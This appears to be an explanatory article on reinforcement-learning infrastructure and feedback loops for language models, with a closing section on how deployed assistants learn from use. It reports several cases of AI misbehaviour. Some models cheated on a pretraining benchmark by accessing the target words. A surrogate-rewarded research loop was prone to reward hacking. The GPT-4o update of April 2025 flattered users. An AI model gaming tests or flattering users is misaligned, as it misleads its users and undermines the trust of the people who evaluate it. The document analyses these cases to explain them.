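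Slow rollouts cause another delay, because under GRPO the rest of a group has to wait for its slowest rollout. In a third run, on newer GB300 chips, Chen and colleagues allowed rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens. Between 3 and 8 percent of them reached that limit, and one took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours.

Chikhi and colleagues tried to reduce this waiting by training a small model to predict the length of each answer. They then grouped prompts with similar predicted answer lengths so that short answers would not wait for long ones. With grouping alone, the short groups arrived in a rush, and the trainer was then idle until the long ones finished. They therefore mixed short and long groups to keep the supply steady. In complete training runs, this scheduling cut the average step from 238 to 212 seconds.

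Most of the new system's speed-up came from other sources. On 64 Huawei chips, a training step took 927 seconds in a system that alternated between generating and training, about 537 seconds in an existing system that did both at once, and 215 seconds in the new one. The three systems differ in many details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

### Dividing the chips

If one side keeps waiting for the other, the obvious remedy is to move chips between them. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, give the formula that Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, uses as a first guess. Suppose that a step uses B rollouts, that each contains L tokens written by the model on average, and that the model reads r new input tokens, such as the output of a command, for every token it writes. There are n<sub>i</sub> generating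 GPUs, each writing s<sub>roll</sub> tokens a second, and n<sub>t</sub> training GPUs, each processing s<sub>train</sub> tokens a second. Then

generating time = B L / (n<sub>i</sub> s<sub>roll</sub>)

training time = B L (1 + r) / (n<sub>t</sub> s<sub>train</sub>)

The step is shortest when the two are equal, which gives

n<sub>t</sub> / n<sub>i</sub> = (1 + r) s<sub>roll</sub> / s<sub>train</sub>

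The batch size and the rollout length cancel out of the ratio of training chips to generating chips. In the Qwen run, each generating chip produced 0.0102 rollouts a second and each training chip could process 0.0430, so the ratio should have been 0.24, or about 49 training chips and 207 generating chips instead of 64 and 192. The step would then have taken about 243 seconds, only 7 percent less, because the original split was already close. Adjusting the split in the same way would shorten the step in the GLM-5 run by nearly 40 percent. Both estimates assume that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips and that the model still fits in the memory of fewer training chips.

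Developers disagree about how much computing power reinforcement learning needs for generation. Poolside used two to three times as many chips for generation as for training, much like the Qwen run. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano calls the need for more generation chips a myth that comes from inefficient open-source software. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so in theory generation should need only a third as many chips as training.

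Cassano's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the generator keeps its chips fully busy and wastes nothing. If a system discarded 60 percent of its rollouts after completing them, the generator would need five-sixths as many chips as the trainer instead of a third. Long rollouts also fill the chips' memory, which limits how many each chip can generate at once. Better software can probably bring the actual ratio much closer to the theoretical one without reaching it.

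Adding chips to both sides makes steps faster, but the speedup is sometimes expensive. Chikhi and colleagues timed their system at four sizes while training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their timings.

| Chips | Seconds per step | Steps per day | Chip-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 776 | 111 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 288 | 300 | 2.6 |
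| 64 | 215 | 401 | 3.8 |
| 128 | 147 | 588 | 5.2 |

With 16 chips split evenly between the generator and the trainer, generation was the main bottleneck. Adding 16 more to the generator tripled its size and made each step faster and cheaper. Going from 32 to 128 chips roughly doubled both the speed and the cost of each step. At 128 chips the trainer had become the bottleneck, so more chips for the generator would not have helped.

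### Old rollouts and long tasks

All of these faster systems are asynchronous, meaning the generator keeps writing while the trainer changes the weights, so rollouts can go stale before they finish. Chen and colleagues set the maximum staleness at 16 steps in the Qwen run, or about 70 minutes at 263 seconds per step. A rollout that takes longer is too old to use, even if it solves the problem. At that pace, the 7,500-second rollout from their other run would have been 28 updates old.

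Speeding up the loop makes this worse. If each step took half as long, the same limit would run out after 35 minutes. Baronio and colleagues estimate the typical staleness as

staleness ≈ c n<sub>i</sub> / B

where c is the number of rollouts that each generating chip works on at once. With 4,096 rollouts in progress and 512 used per step, a rollout is about 8 updates old when the trainer uses it. Doubling the number of generating chips would raise that to 16. A larger batch would bring it down again, but the model would then get fewer updates from the same number of rollouts. For a given limit on staleness, developers can have very frequent updates or very long tasks, but it is hard to have both.

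Time in transit also ages a rollout. Chikhi and colleagues estimate its staleness on arrival as

staleness ≈ Q + (T<sub>save</sub> + T<sub>convert</sub> + T<sub>load</sub> + T<sub>generate</sub>) / T<sub>train</sub>

where Q is the number of batches already waiting for the trainer, and the times are for saving the new weights, converting them for the generator, loading them, writing the rollouts and running one training step. In one run this came to about 3.3 steps. Saving and converting the weights may never hold up the trainer, but they still make the rollouts older.

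Nobody seems to know exactly how much staleness a model can tolerate. After earlier experiments, Poolside chose a limit of 10 steps as a compromise between speed and stability, but its rollouts never reached that limit. Chikhi and colleagues found no visible harm at a staleness of 3.3 steps, though they trained for only 30 steps, on maze puzzles. The safe limit probably depends on how much each update changes the model, so a limit from one run may not suit another.

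Long rollouts become less stale if the generator can switch to new weights partway through. It pauses, loads the new weights and continues from the text it has already written. Cursor trained Composer 2 this way. If a rollout spans 16 updates and the model writes at a steady pace, the average token is then about 8 updates old instead of 16. The first tokens are still 16 updates old, however, so a program that measures a rollout's age from its start will still reject it. The switch can also take extra computing time. Poolside's generator, for example, discards its stored calculations about the earlier text and redoes them with the new weights.

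In a fourth run, Chen and colleagues saved unfinished rollouts and resumed them later. When a batch was full or new weights arrived, the generator stopped any rollouts still in progress and put them back in the queue. This avoids throwing away work, but a half-finished coding task includes half-finished edits to files, so the system has to keep the sandbox as well. Chen and colleagues could not recover sandboxes that broke during the pause, so they marked those rollouts as failures.

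Resuming also makes the learning signal less reliable. The newer version of the model continues from edits it did not make, and might not have made, but training rewards or penalizes it for the whole result. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate.

### Sending the new weights

The generator needs new weights after every step or two. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) report in *WeightBridge* that a model with about a trillion weights takes up 2.05 terabytes. In one production workload, they found that weight transfers left chips idle for up to 27 percent of the total run time. Removing those stalls would allow up to 37 percent more steps in the same time.

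After each step of the Composer 2 run, Cursor's trainer uploaded only the differences between the new weights and the previous version, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a model of about a trillion weights. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the differences from ordinary cloud storage and rebuilt the model. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran the generator, told Sequoia Capital that a training step took 5 to 15 minutes. A transfer usually took less than a minute, and the generator paused for about 30 seconds, or 3 to 10 percent of a step, to load the result.

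Small transfers also give developers more choice of hardware. The trainer's chips need very fast connections to one another, and large clusters of that kind are hard to find. The generator can run on smaller clusters far away. Cursor borrowed chips that served its previous model, at hours when few customers were using it.

The differences are small even though every update adjusts nearly all the weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding hides most of the changes. The trainer keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight, but the generator typically uses a rounded 16-bit copy. Near 0.02, the values that the common 16-bit format can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so an update that moves a weight by 0.000001 usually leaves the rounded copy unchanged. The precise copy accumulates these changes, and after about a hundred similar updates the rounded copy changes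 too. In one test on a 30-billion-weight model, a step changed over 99 percent of the precise weights but only 0.6 percent of the rounded ones.

The system that Hu and colleagues built sends only the rounded weights that have changed, along with their positions. After compression, each changed weight takes about 3.2 bytes, against 2 bytes for every weight in a full copy. With 0.62 percent of the weights changing, the saving is

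2 / (0.0062 × 3.2) ≈ 100 times

The calculated transfer is 60 to 101 times smaller than a full copy for models with 8 to 671 billion weights, and it gives the generator exactly the same weights. The timing tests left out the compression and showed a smaller gain. For a 106-billion-weight model on a slow network, the transfer time still fell from 45.6 seconds to 2.3.

These measurements also help explain a discrepancy in the accounts of Composer 2. Dzhulgakov said that the differences might be 20 times smaller than the one-terabyte model, or about 50 gigabytes, whereas Cursor's own report gives a few gigabytes. A trillion weights fill one terabyte if each takes 8 bits. At that precision, Hu and colleagues found that only about 0.07 percent of weights changed per step, which for Composer 2 would be roughly 700 million weights, or two to three gigabytes with their positions. Cursor's figure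 is therefore plausible, and Dzhulgakov was probably giving a cautious round number.

Jiang and colleagues speed up transfers of the full weights instead. Many systems send the entire model to every generating machine, even when each machine needs only part of it. Their system, WeightBridge, works out which parts each machine needs and lets the generating machines pass parts to one another. A coding agent connected WeightBridge to an existing training system in about 25 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for tests. This cut the transfer time for a 30-billion-weight model from 3.57 seconds to 0.18. A second agent, working without WeightBridge, cut it only to 2.51 seconds.

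For a model of that size on a fast network, transfer time hardly matters. Even a 3.57-second transfer would be little more than 1 percent of the 263-second step. Transfer time matters much more for very large models and distant clusters. Hu and colleagues list one system that reportedly takes 740 seconds to transfer a model of about a terabyte, which is longer than two complete steps of the Qwen run.

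### From faster steps to a whole run

Baronio and colleagues report that Cognition's training steps became six times faster in three months, after adjusting for batch size. Part of the gain came from running the generator with 4-bit numbers, which made generation two to three times as fast as with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Faster connections between chips also sped up training by a factor of 1.5.

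The trainer recalculates the probability of every token in a rollout, and its results should match the generator's, but rounding from less precise numbers makes them differ slightly. The problem is worse in the many large models that send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. A tiny difference can send a token through different experts in the trainer, which then adjusts parts of the model that played no role in writing the token. Cursor's generator therefore records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. Dzhulgakov said that removing most of the mismatch slows the system by a few percent, while removing all of it could make the system two or three times slower.

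A faster step does not shorten a whole project by the same proportion. Huawei used the scheduler by Chikhi and colleagues to train a model for telecommunications work, and the training period fell from more than three months to two months, a reduction of a third or a little more. In the benchmark, the complete system had cut the time per step by 77 percent. The project may have started from a faster system than the benchmark did, and a training period can also include work that faster steps don't shorten, such as fixing failures and checking results.

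At the speed of the Qwen run, 500 steps would take about 36 hours and cost $33,000 to $64,000 at July's advertised prices. Renting the same 256 chips for two months would cost $1.3 million to $2.5 million.

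## Experiments that take hours, days or months

The training runs described so far used automatic tests that finish quickly. When a test takes a day, each cycle of the loop takes at least a day, and faster weight transfers or a better division of the chips hardly shorten it.

Unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer, are among the fastest experiments, as are programs that check mathematical proofs. In the Qwen3-235B run, a whole step, tests included, took 263 seconds. Testing an idea by training a small language model takes longer. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) limits each such run to 5 minutes, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows 25 minutes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 runs that took 510 hours in total, or 1.7 hours each.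 In the laboratory work described in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), most of the protein-making reactions incubated for about 20 hours. The outcomes of businesses, court cases and elections take months or years, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026).

| Experiment | Time for one result | Results in 30 days, one after another |
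|---|---|---|
| Training step with unit tests (Chen and colleagues) | 263 seconds | about 9,900 |
| Very short model-training run (Karpathy) | 5 minutes | about 8,600 |
| Short model-training run (Si and colleagues) | 25 minutes | about 1,700 |
| Longer model-training run (Lin and colleagues) | 1.7 hours | about 420 |
| Protein-making reaction (Smith and colleagues) | 20 hours | 36 |
| Business, court case or election (Patel) | months or years | usually none |

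The last column shows roughly the most updates a model could go through in a month if each update had to wait for results from the previous version. Running more experiments in parallel gives each update more data but doesn't allow more updates in the month.

### Checkable but hard to repeat

Progress can also be slow when experiments are hard to repeat. In June 2026, Patel argued that reinforcement learning makes fast progress only in domains that are both checkable and repeatable, or "grindable", as he calls it. A domain is grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel, each from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds the same way. Coding qualifies because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the same software.

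Patel's main example of a domain that falls short is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications as a person would. Checking the result is easy, since the right item is either in the shopping basket or not. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason computer use had improved more slowly than coding and mathematics. He also mentions a shortage of good training data with images and the large amount of context that video takes up, but he doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes.

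Copies are needed because GRPO updates a model by comparing several attempts at the same task. Other policy-gradient methods can use a single attempt, but one outcome still doesn't show which of the many earlier actions mattered. If a company fails after two years, nobody can rerun those years with a lower price in the first month.

One reply is that AI can build the missing simulators. A developer can make a working copy of Gmail or Slack and let any number of agents practise in it. Patel accepts much of this. Copies took a lot of human labour to build when he wrote, but he expects computer use to improve quickly once coding models can make accurate ones. Rebuilding a complex application is also a good training task for a coding model, so the same work would improve both coding and computer use.

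He doesn't think the same reply works for running a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. That seems right, because simulators of these tasks would be much less accurate. A copied shopping site only has to follow the original's rules, and a developer can compare the two page by page. A simulated electorate has to predict how millions of people would react to something they have never seen, and real elections are too rare for developers to correct its errors often.

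AI companies are betting that a model trained on enough repeatable tasks will learn to plan and adapt well enough to handle the others. Patel considers this an open question but doubts that the skills will carry over that far. He cites a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. This is weak evidence, since the remark concerns the length of the text rather than the kind of task.

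### When the experiment is a training run

Training a small language model takes longer than running unit tests, but a developer can repeat it as often as the budget allows. It is also the obvious experiment for a loop in which AI is meant to improve AI.

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, built a very simple version. A coding agent gets one file of training code for a small model and one chip. It edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before, and tries again. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in one two-day session the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the 20 changes made training a somewhat larger model 11 percent faster.

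The time limit keeps the pace steady, but it also affects which changes the agent finds. A change that helps only after an hour of training looks useless after five minutes. The best settings also depend on the chip, because a faster chip does more training in the same time. The 11 percent is therefore the most informative result, although it comes from only one larger model, itself still fairly small.

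Critics told Karpathy that he had mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically finding better model designs. He replied that those methods were far weaker, since his agent can write any code it likes, look things up online and learn from its previous experiments. But the agent's own weights never change. As Kahn points out, it is tuning a different and much less capable model.

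Si and colleagues tested whether retraining the agent on its results would improve its ideas. They had good reason to run the ideas instead of asking experts to judge them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an earlier study in which reviewers rated research ideas before and after people carried them out. The average effectiveness rating fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for AI-written ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for human ideas.

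Si and colleagues built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the code on a cluster and returns a score. They gave it two problems. The first was to pretrain a model with 124 million weights as well as possible in 25 minutes on eight chips, and the second was to improve a GRPO program that trains a 1.5-billion-weight model to solve mathematics problems. During development, some models cheated at the pretraining problem by giving the small model access to the words it was supposed to predict, so the researchers locked the evaluation settings.

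The first method left the weights of the idea-writing models unchanged and put earlier results in the prompt. In each round, a model wrote 50 or 80 ideas, some combining earlier successes and others deliberately different. Within ten rounds, the best idea for the mathematics problem had raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, just above the 68.8 percent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. The best pretraining idea cut the time needed to reach a target score from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas in later rounds, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

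The researchers then used the same scores to train Qwen3-30B with GRPO. For the pretraining problem, each batch contained 128 ideas and used up to 1,024 GPUs. Over 68 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each batch got no better. The number of ideas that were versions of the same two simple changes rose from 51 to 119 per batch. Complicated ideas were more likely to crash and score zero, so the model learned to propose simple ideas with less reasoning beforehand. At 25 minutes a batch, the 68 rounds took at least 28 hours and as many as 29,000 GPU-hours.

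GRPO raised the average, as it is designed to, but research usually needs one excellent idea, which TTT-Discover's training favours. Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas that were too similar, but stopped after seeing no clear benefit in the early rounds. Their results don't prove that search is better than retraining, because the search used much stronger models. Si and colleagues also didn't test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data.

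An AI system can also carry lessons from one project to the next as written findings. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system called Qiushi Engine researched ways for a model to learn from only ten million words of text. The system built one model, ran experiments to find out what had helped, and used the findings to train a second. The score rose from 42.02 to 42.25, a small gain for an extra stage of research. The second model took first place on a public leaderboard in September 2026, where the best outside entry scored 41.80.

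### Predicting results instead of measuring them

Reinforcement learning on real training runs quickly becomes unaffordable. Lin and colleagues give an example with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals for each situation:

100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 training runs

25,600 × 45 GPU-hours = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

At their price of $14.21 per GPU-hour, this comes to more than $16 million. The 45 GPU-hours are for a model with 486 million weights, tiny by current standards. Their own 300 runs averaged 14 GPU-hours, which would bring the total down to about $5 million.

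Running the experiments in parallel would save time but no money. A 45-GPU-hour run takes 5.6 hours on eight GPUs. Testing all 256 proposals for one update at the same time would need 2,048 GPUs, and 100 updates would then take 23 days.

Lin and colleagues instead use a surrogate, which is a quick prediction of an experiment's result. In their system, LM2LM, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B proposes changes to the training of a small model, such as a different learning-rate schedule. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol reads records of real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help. When the researchers do run an experiment, GPT-6 Astra writes the code. Training changes only Qwen's weights.

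The gain from a proposal is

g = b − ℓ

where b is the small model's prediction error with its standard training and ℓ is the error after the change. The program divides the predicted gain by the typical spread for that task and cuts off extreme values, so that one task or one wild prediction can't dominate an update. It also gives a small bonus to unusual kinds of proposal and ranks repeated ones below all new ones, which should help prevent the kind of collapse that Si and colleagues saw.

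A surrogate brings a new danger. Averaged over the proposals that the model currently writes,

real gain = predicted gain + (real gain − predicted gain)

Training raises the predicted gain without measuring the error in brackets. If the surrogate overrates some change, the model learns to propose it more often, which is reward hacking. Predicted gains then rise while real gains stagnate or fall.

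LM2LM limits the effect of the surrogate's errors by running a few real experiments. It starts with 100 records and pauses after steps 16, 40 and 64 to run a total of 100 more experiments, chosen from the proposals that the surrogate rates highest. Training is about to reinforce those proposals, so errors in their ratings do the most harm. The results go into GPT-6-sol's context, and its weights stay the same.

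One of these errors concerned how much text a small model should process before each update. The surrogate predicted a reward of about +1 for one change to this setting, but the real reward was about −1.5. Without corrections, the share of proposals for that model family that included the change grew from 30 to 79 percent by step 64. In LM2LM, the first round of real experiments tested the change seven times, and five of those tests made the small model worse. The surrogate's predicted reward then fell, and the share dropped to 8 percent.

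The uncorrected surrogate eventually did worse than chance. Given two proposals for the same situation, it picked the better one 72 percent of the time at step 16 but only 37 percent at step 128. The corrected surrogate was still right 61 percent of the time at step 128, and this modest accuracy was enough for training to keep working.

More real data helped even without targeted corrections. When the surrogate had 200 records from the start and received no more, the average gain on conventional language models was 14.8 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), compared with 17.1 for LM2LM with the same number of real runs. When the researchers picked proposals at random for the three rounds of corrections, the gain was only 10.8. With so few records, a single misleading result can have a large effect. In this case, one randomly chosen experiment happened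 to turn out well, and the surrogate's predictions then favored a change that did harm elsewhere.

The researchers ran the trained model's proposals on ten held-out tasks, which differed from the training tasks in model size or training budget. On conventional models, the proposals gained an average of 17.1, which cut prediction error by about 1.3 percent. The untrained Qwen's proposals made the models worse by an average of 7.9. GPT-6-sol's proposals gained 6.5 with no records in its context and 6.2 with all 300. On diffusion models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing it in order, LM2LM gained 0.071 nats per token (another measure of prediction error), and GPT-6-sol with the records gained 0.049.

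On conventional models, LM2LM beat GPT-6-sol, which had access to 300 records, in only 51.7 percent of 60 test situations. It won 11 of 12 in the Qwen3 family, where its gains were very large, and lost all 17 in the NanoChat family, where neither model's proposals made much difference. Its high average therefore depends heavily on the Qwen3 family. On diffusion models, LM2LM won 72.2 percent of 18 situations. About 39 percent of its proposals for conventional models made them worse, compared with 30 percent of the proposals from GPT-6-sol with the records.

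Some of the skill seems to carry over to new model families. When Lin and colleagues removed everything about Qwen3 from the training and the records, LM2LM's proposals for Qwen3 models still gained 53.7 on average, compared with 21.6 for proposals from GPT-6-sol, which was given records from the other families.

The 200 real runs took a combined 339 hours, and all the predictions together took about 4. Real runs and predictions cost $40,100, and training Qwen cost another $16,100. The total of $56,200 is about a ninetieth of the $5 million estimate, though it leaves out the cost of writing proposals and code. Nobody has trained the same model on real results alone, so it is unclear how much less the model learned because of the surrogate's errors.

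Ordinary fine-tuning on the same experiments failed. After Qwen was trained on the 114 records with a positive result, its proposals for conventional models were worse than before, with an average loss of 23. A few hundred past experiments were much more useful for predicting results than as examples for the model to copy.

Unlike autoresearch, LM2LM changes the weights of the model that does the research. But the held-out models had at most 486 million weights, and Lin and colleagues didn't use the trained Qwen to improve a model of its own size. Part of Qwen's gain may come from GPT-6-sol, a stronger model whose judgement supplied the rewards.

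### Laboratory loops

Better chips shorten training runs but don't speed up chemical reactions. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of in living cells.

In each round, GPT-5 designed plates that each tested 78 recipes, with four copies of every recipe. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the reactions and measured how much protein each one made. GPT-5 received the results as a data file and designed the next round.

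Smith and colleagues report six rounds in six months, the last three in two months. The laboratory tried about 36,000 recipes, including those in follow-up tests. The cost of the test protein fell to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27 percent. They describe no change to GPT-5's weights between rounds, so any learning took place in its context.

Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, less than 3 percent of the six months, so shorter incubation would save little time in a loop like this. Preparing and running the plates took time, since the last round alone used 128, and people kept improving the process. They diluted some ingredients so that the robots could measure them more accurately, bought new ones that GPT-5 had suggested, switched to different DNA and found a better way to prepare the cell extract.

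These changes also make it hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed. Results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous best recipe, but the new DNA and extract were introduced in the same round. The standard procedure used less extract and DNA than the previous best recipe, and those two ingredients make up most of the cost. The smaller amounts account for roughly $110 of the $276 saved per gram, based on the published prices. GPT-5 worked on the rest of the recipe, which affects the cost mainly by changing the yield. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the work covered a single protein and still needed experienced people in the laboratory.

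Smith and colleagues say that a laboratory like this produces enough data for reinforcement learning. The number of results supports this claim, since 36,000 recipes is more than the 25,600 proposals in Lin and colleagues' example. But the results arrived in six batches, so a model that needed fresh results for every update would have been updated about six times in half a year. Even if each round took 20 hours, 100 updates would take 83 days.

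Language models can learn something from laboratory results without retraining. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tests this on CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to find the ones that affect a cell in a particular way. The models chose worse experiments when the researchers hid the results of earlier rounds, so the models had been using those results. A system trained specifically to respond to such feedback did even better.

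Some laboratory loops update a specialised predictor between rounds, but not the language model. In *ProTEUS*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how mutations affect what a protein does. The predictor picks a batch of mutated proteins, the laboratory measures them, and the measurements update the predictor before the next batch. With at most 100 tested variants, this produced versions of two enzymes more than ten times as active as the natural ones. A language model ran the workflow and wrote explanations to help scientists choose among the candidates, but the loop did not retrain it.

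Zhang and colleagues used existing data to simulate five rounds of 30 variants each with their system, ProTEUS, and an older one, EVOLVEpro. On a scale adjusted for each protein, the best variant found scored 0.74 on average with ProTEUS and 0.56 with EVOLVEpro. Both systems update their predictions after every round, so the comparison is better evidence about the quality of the predictor than about the value of updating it.

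*WeightLoop* (2026) applies direct weight editing, which Takehi and colleagues used on small language models, to scientific predictors in fields such as cell biology and weather forecasting. After each round, a program uses all the measurements so far to compute a single correction to the original weights, and the corrected predictor chooses the next experiments. Starting from the original weights each time should keep early mistakes from becoming permanent.

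Periodic Labs and Radical AI want to use physical results as the reward for training their AI models. Both companies are building automated laboratories for this, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. In slides from a talk, a Periodic Labs researcher describes the company's starting point for reinforcement learning as an important bottleneck that is only "(weakly) verifiable".

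## How most deployed assistants learn from use

The automated laboratory gave GPT-5 six batches of results in six months, whereas users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini provide feedback every minute, whenever they correct an answer, rate it or give up and ask again. As of December 2026, this feedback can affect later answers in two ways. The software may save a note and add it to the context of the same user's next chat, which can happen almost at once. Or, if the user's settings allow it, the developer may use the conversation to train a later release, which probably takes months, and the weights stay the same in the meantime.

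### Notes that return to the context

The memory features of all three assistants work roughly the same way. A program saves information about the user as text, looks for the parts that matter to a new request, and puts them into the context window before the model answers.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. The first version, from April 2024, saved notes only during a chat, usually after a clear cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These notes went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that writes and revises notes using many past chats. The version launched in June 2026 changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT goes back to suggesting restaurants near the user's home. Updating memory this way takes computing power even without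 training, and OpenAI could offer the new version to free users only after cutting the compute it needed for them to about a fifth of its earlier level.

Claude's older memory system summarised a user's chats every 24 hours. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced it for most users with short files, one per topic, that Claude updates during the chat (Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date, whereas the older system could take up to a day to add it. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats on request and add what it finds to the context (Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*).

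Google has to deal with much more text. Gemini 3 has a context window of 1 million tokens, but a user's emails and photos often exceed that many times over. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls Google's solution context packing. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches their email for the booking and arrival time, looks up past restaurant reservations, and works only with what it finds.

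The same document lists ways this goes wrong. A user says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Another user, who likes coffee shops, asks for help planning a trip to Australia and gets a tour of its coffee shops. Saving more notes would not fix either problem, because the correction had too little effect on the first answer and an old interest had too much effect on the second.

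Notes also help only the person they are about. If a thousand programmers correct the same mistake, the system can save a thousand notes, but the next programmer will still run into it. Fixing the mistake for everyone requires changing the shared instructions or the weights.

### From a chat to a later release

Developers need permission to train on most of these conversations. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, education and healthcare workspaces (OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*).

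Anthropic (2025) gave existing users of its consumer plans until October 8 of that year to choose whether their chats could be used to train its models. Permission covers only new chats and old ones that the user resumes. If the user agrees, Anthropic may keep the data in its training pipelines for up to five years, without the user's identity. The same limit applies to feedback sent to Anthropic, such as thumbs ratings. Otherwise, Anthropic removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days.

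Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google can train on a user's chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on. It deletes the chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Human reviewers read some of them, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better answers for later models to learn from. Google disconnects the reviewed chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. When the setting is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. Feedback includes up to the last 24 hours of chats, which Google may train on.

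Google trains on prompts, responses, and the summaries and excerpts used to produce an answer, but not directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google filters out sensitive details, such as licence plate numbers, before training.

These policies limit how long a company can keep a chat but don't give a date by which it will affect a model. A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose a developer releases an update every T months and stops collecting data L months before each release. A chat then waits between L and L + T months, and on average

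delay = L + T/2

OpenAI reported in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one about every 2.4 months. If filtering, training and testing took one month, the delay between a chat and the release of a model trained on it would have been 1 to 3.4 months, averaging 2.2. For a larger release every six months, with three months of preparation, the delay would be three to nine months. The preparation times are guesses, and many chats are never used for training, but a delay of several months seems likely. Cursor is an exception because it retrains its coding model on live use within hours.

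### The update that flattered users

User ratings are an obvious reward for training an assistant, but giving them too much influence can make it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. This happened on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

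In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. If the training program multiplies the ratings by a factor w and adds them to the main reward, the frank answer wins only when

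0.8 + 0.5w > 0.6 + 0.9w

which requires w to be below 0.5. Above that point, training makes flattery more likely, even though the main reward still favours frankness. This is reward hacking without any malicious users. People rated whether they liked an answer, and the model learned to write answers that people liked.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model from going out. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because it also relied on what users liked.

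OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company also said that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. Memory notes in the context can therefore cause the same kind of problem as a bad update, although a user can delete a note.

### Why developers freeze the weights

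OpenAI could undo the damage in days because it had one earlier model to restore. If every user's feedback changed the weights continuously, there would be no obvious version to go back to. Forgetting and deliberate manipulation are further reasons to keep the weights fixed between releases.

Businesses also want a model to behave the same way from one day to the next. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, said that fixed weights create trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A continuously learning model could treat different users differently, which he considers both a nuisance and a security problem.

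Privacy is a harder problem. A company can delete a chat from its database within 30 days, but it cannot delete the chat's effect on the weights. If all users share those weights, something one person said in confidence might turn up in an answer to someone else. Rules about what to remember are much easier to apply to memories stored as text than to weights. Anthropic, for example, does not let Claude save government ID numbers or immigration status to memory, even if the user asks.

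Giving each user a separate adapter would avoid most of the sharing. Transformer compares an adapter in size to a short iPhone video. At 100 megabytes each, adapters for 500 million people would fill 50 petabytes, which a large AI company could store. Testing them would be much harder. The GPT-4o update was a single model that OpenAI examined before release, and it still went wrong. With personal adapters, a company would have to check 500 million slightly different models and recheck them after every update.

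### Whether the weights have to change

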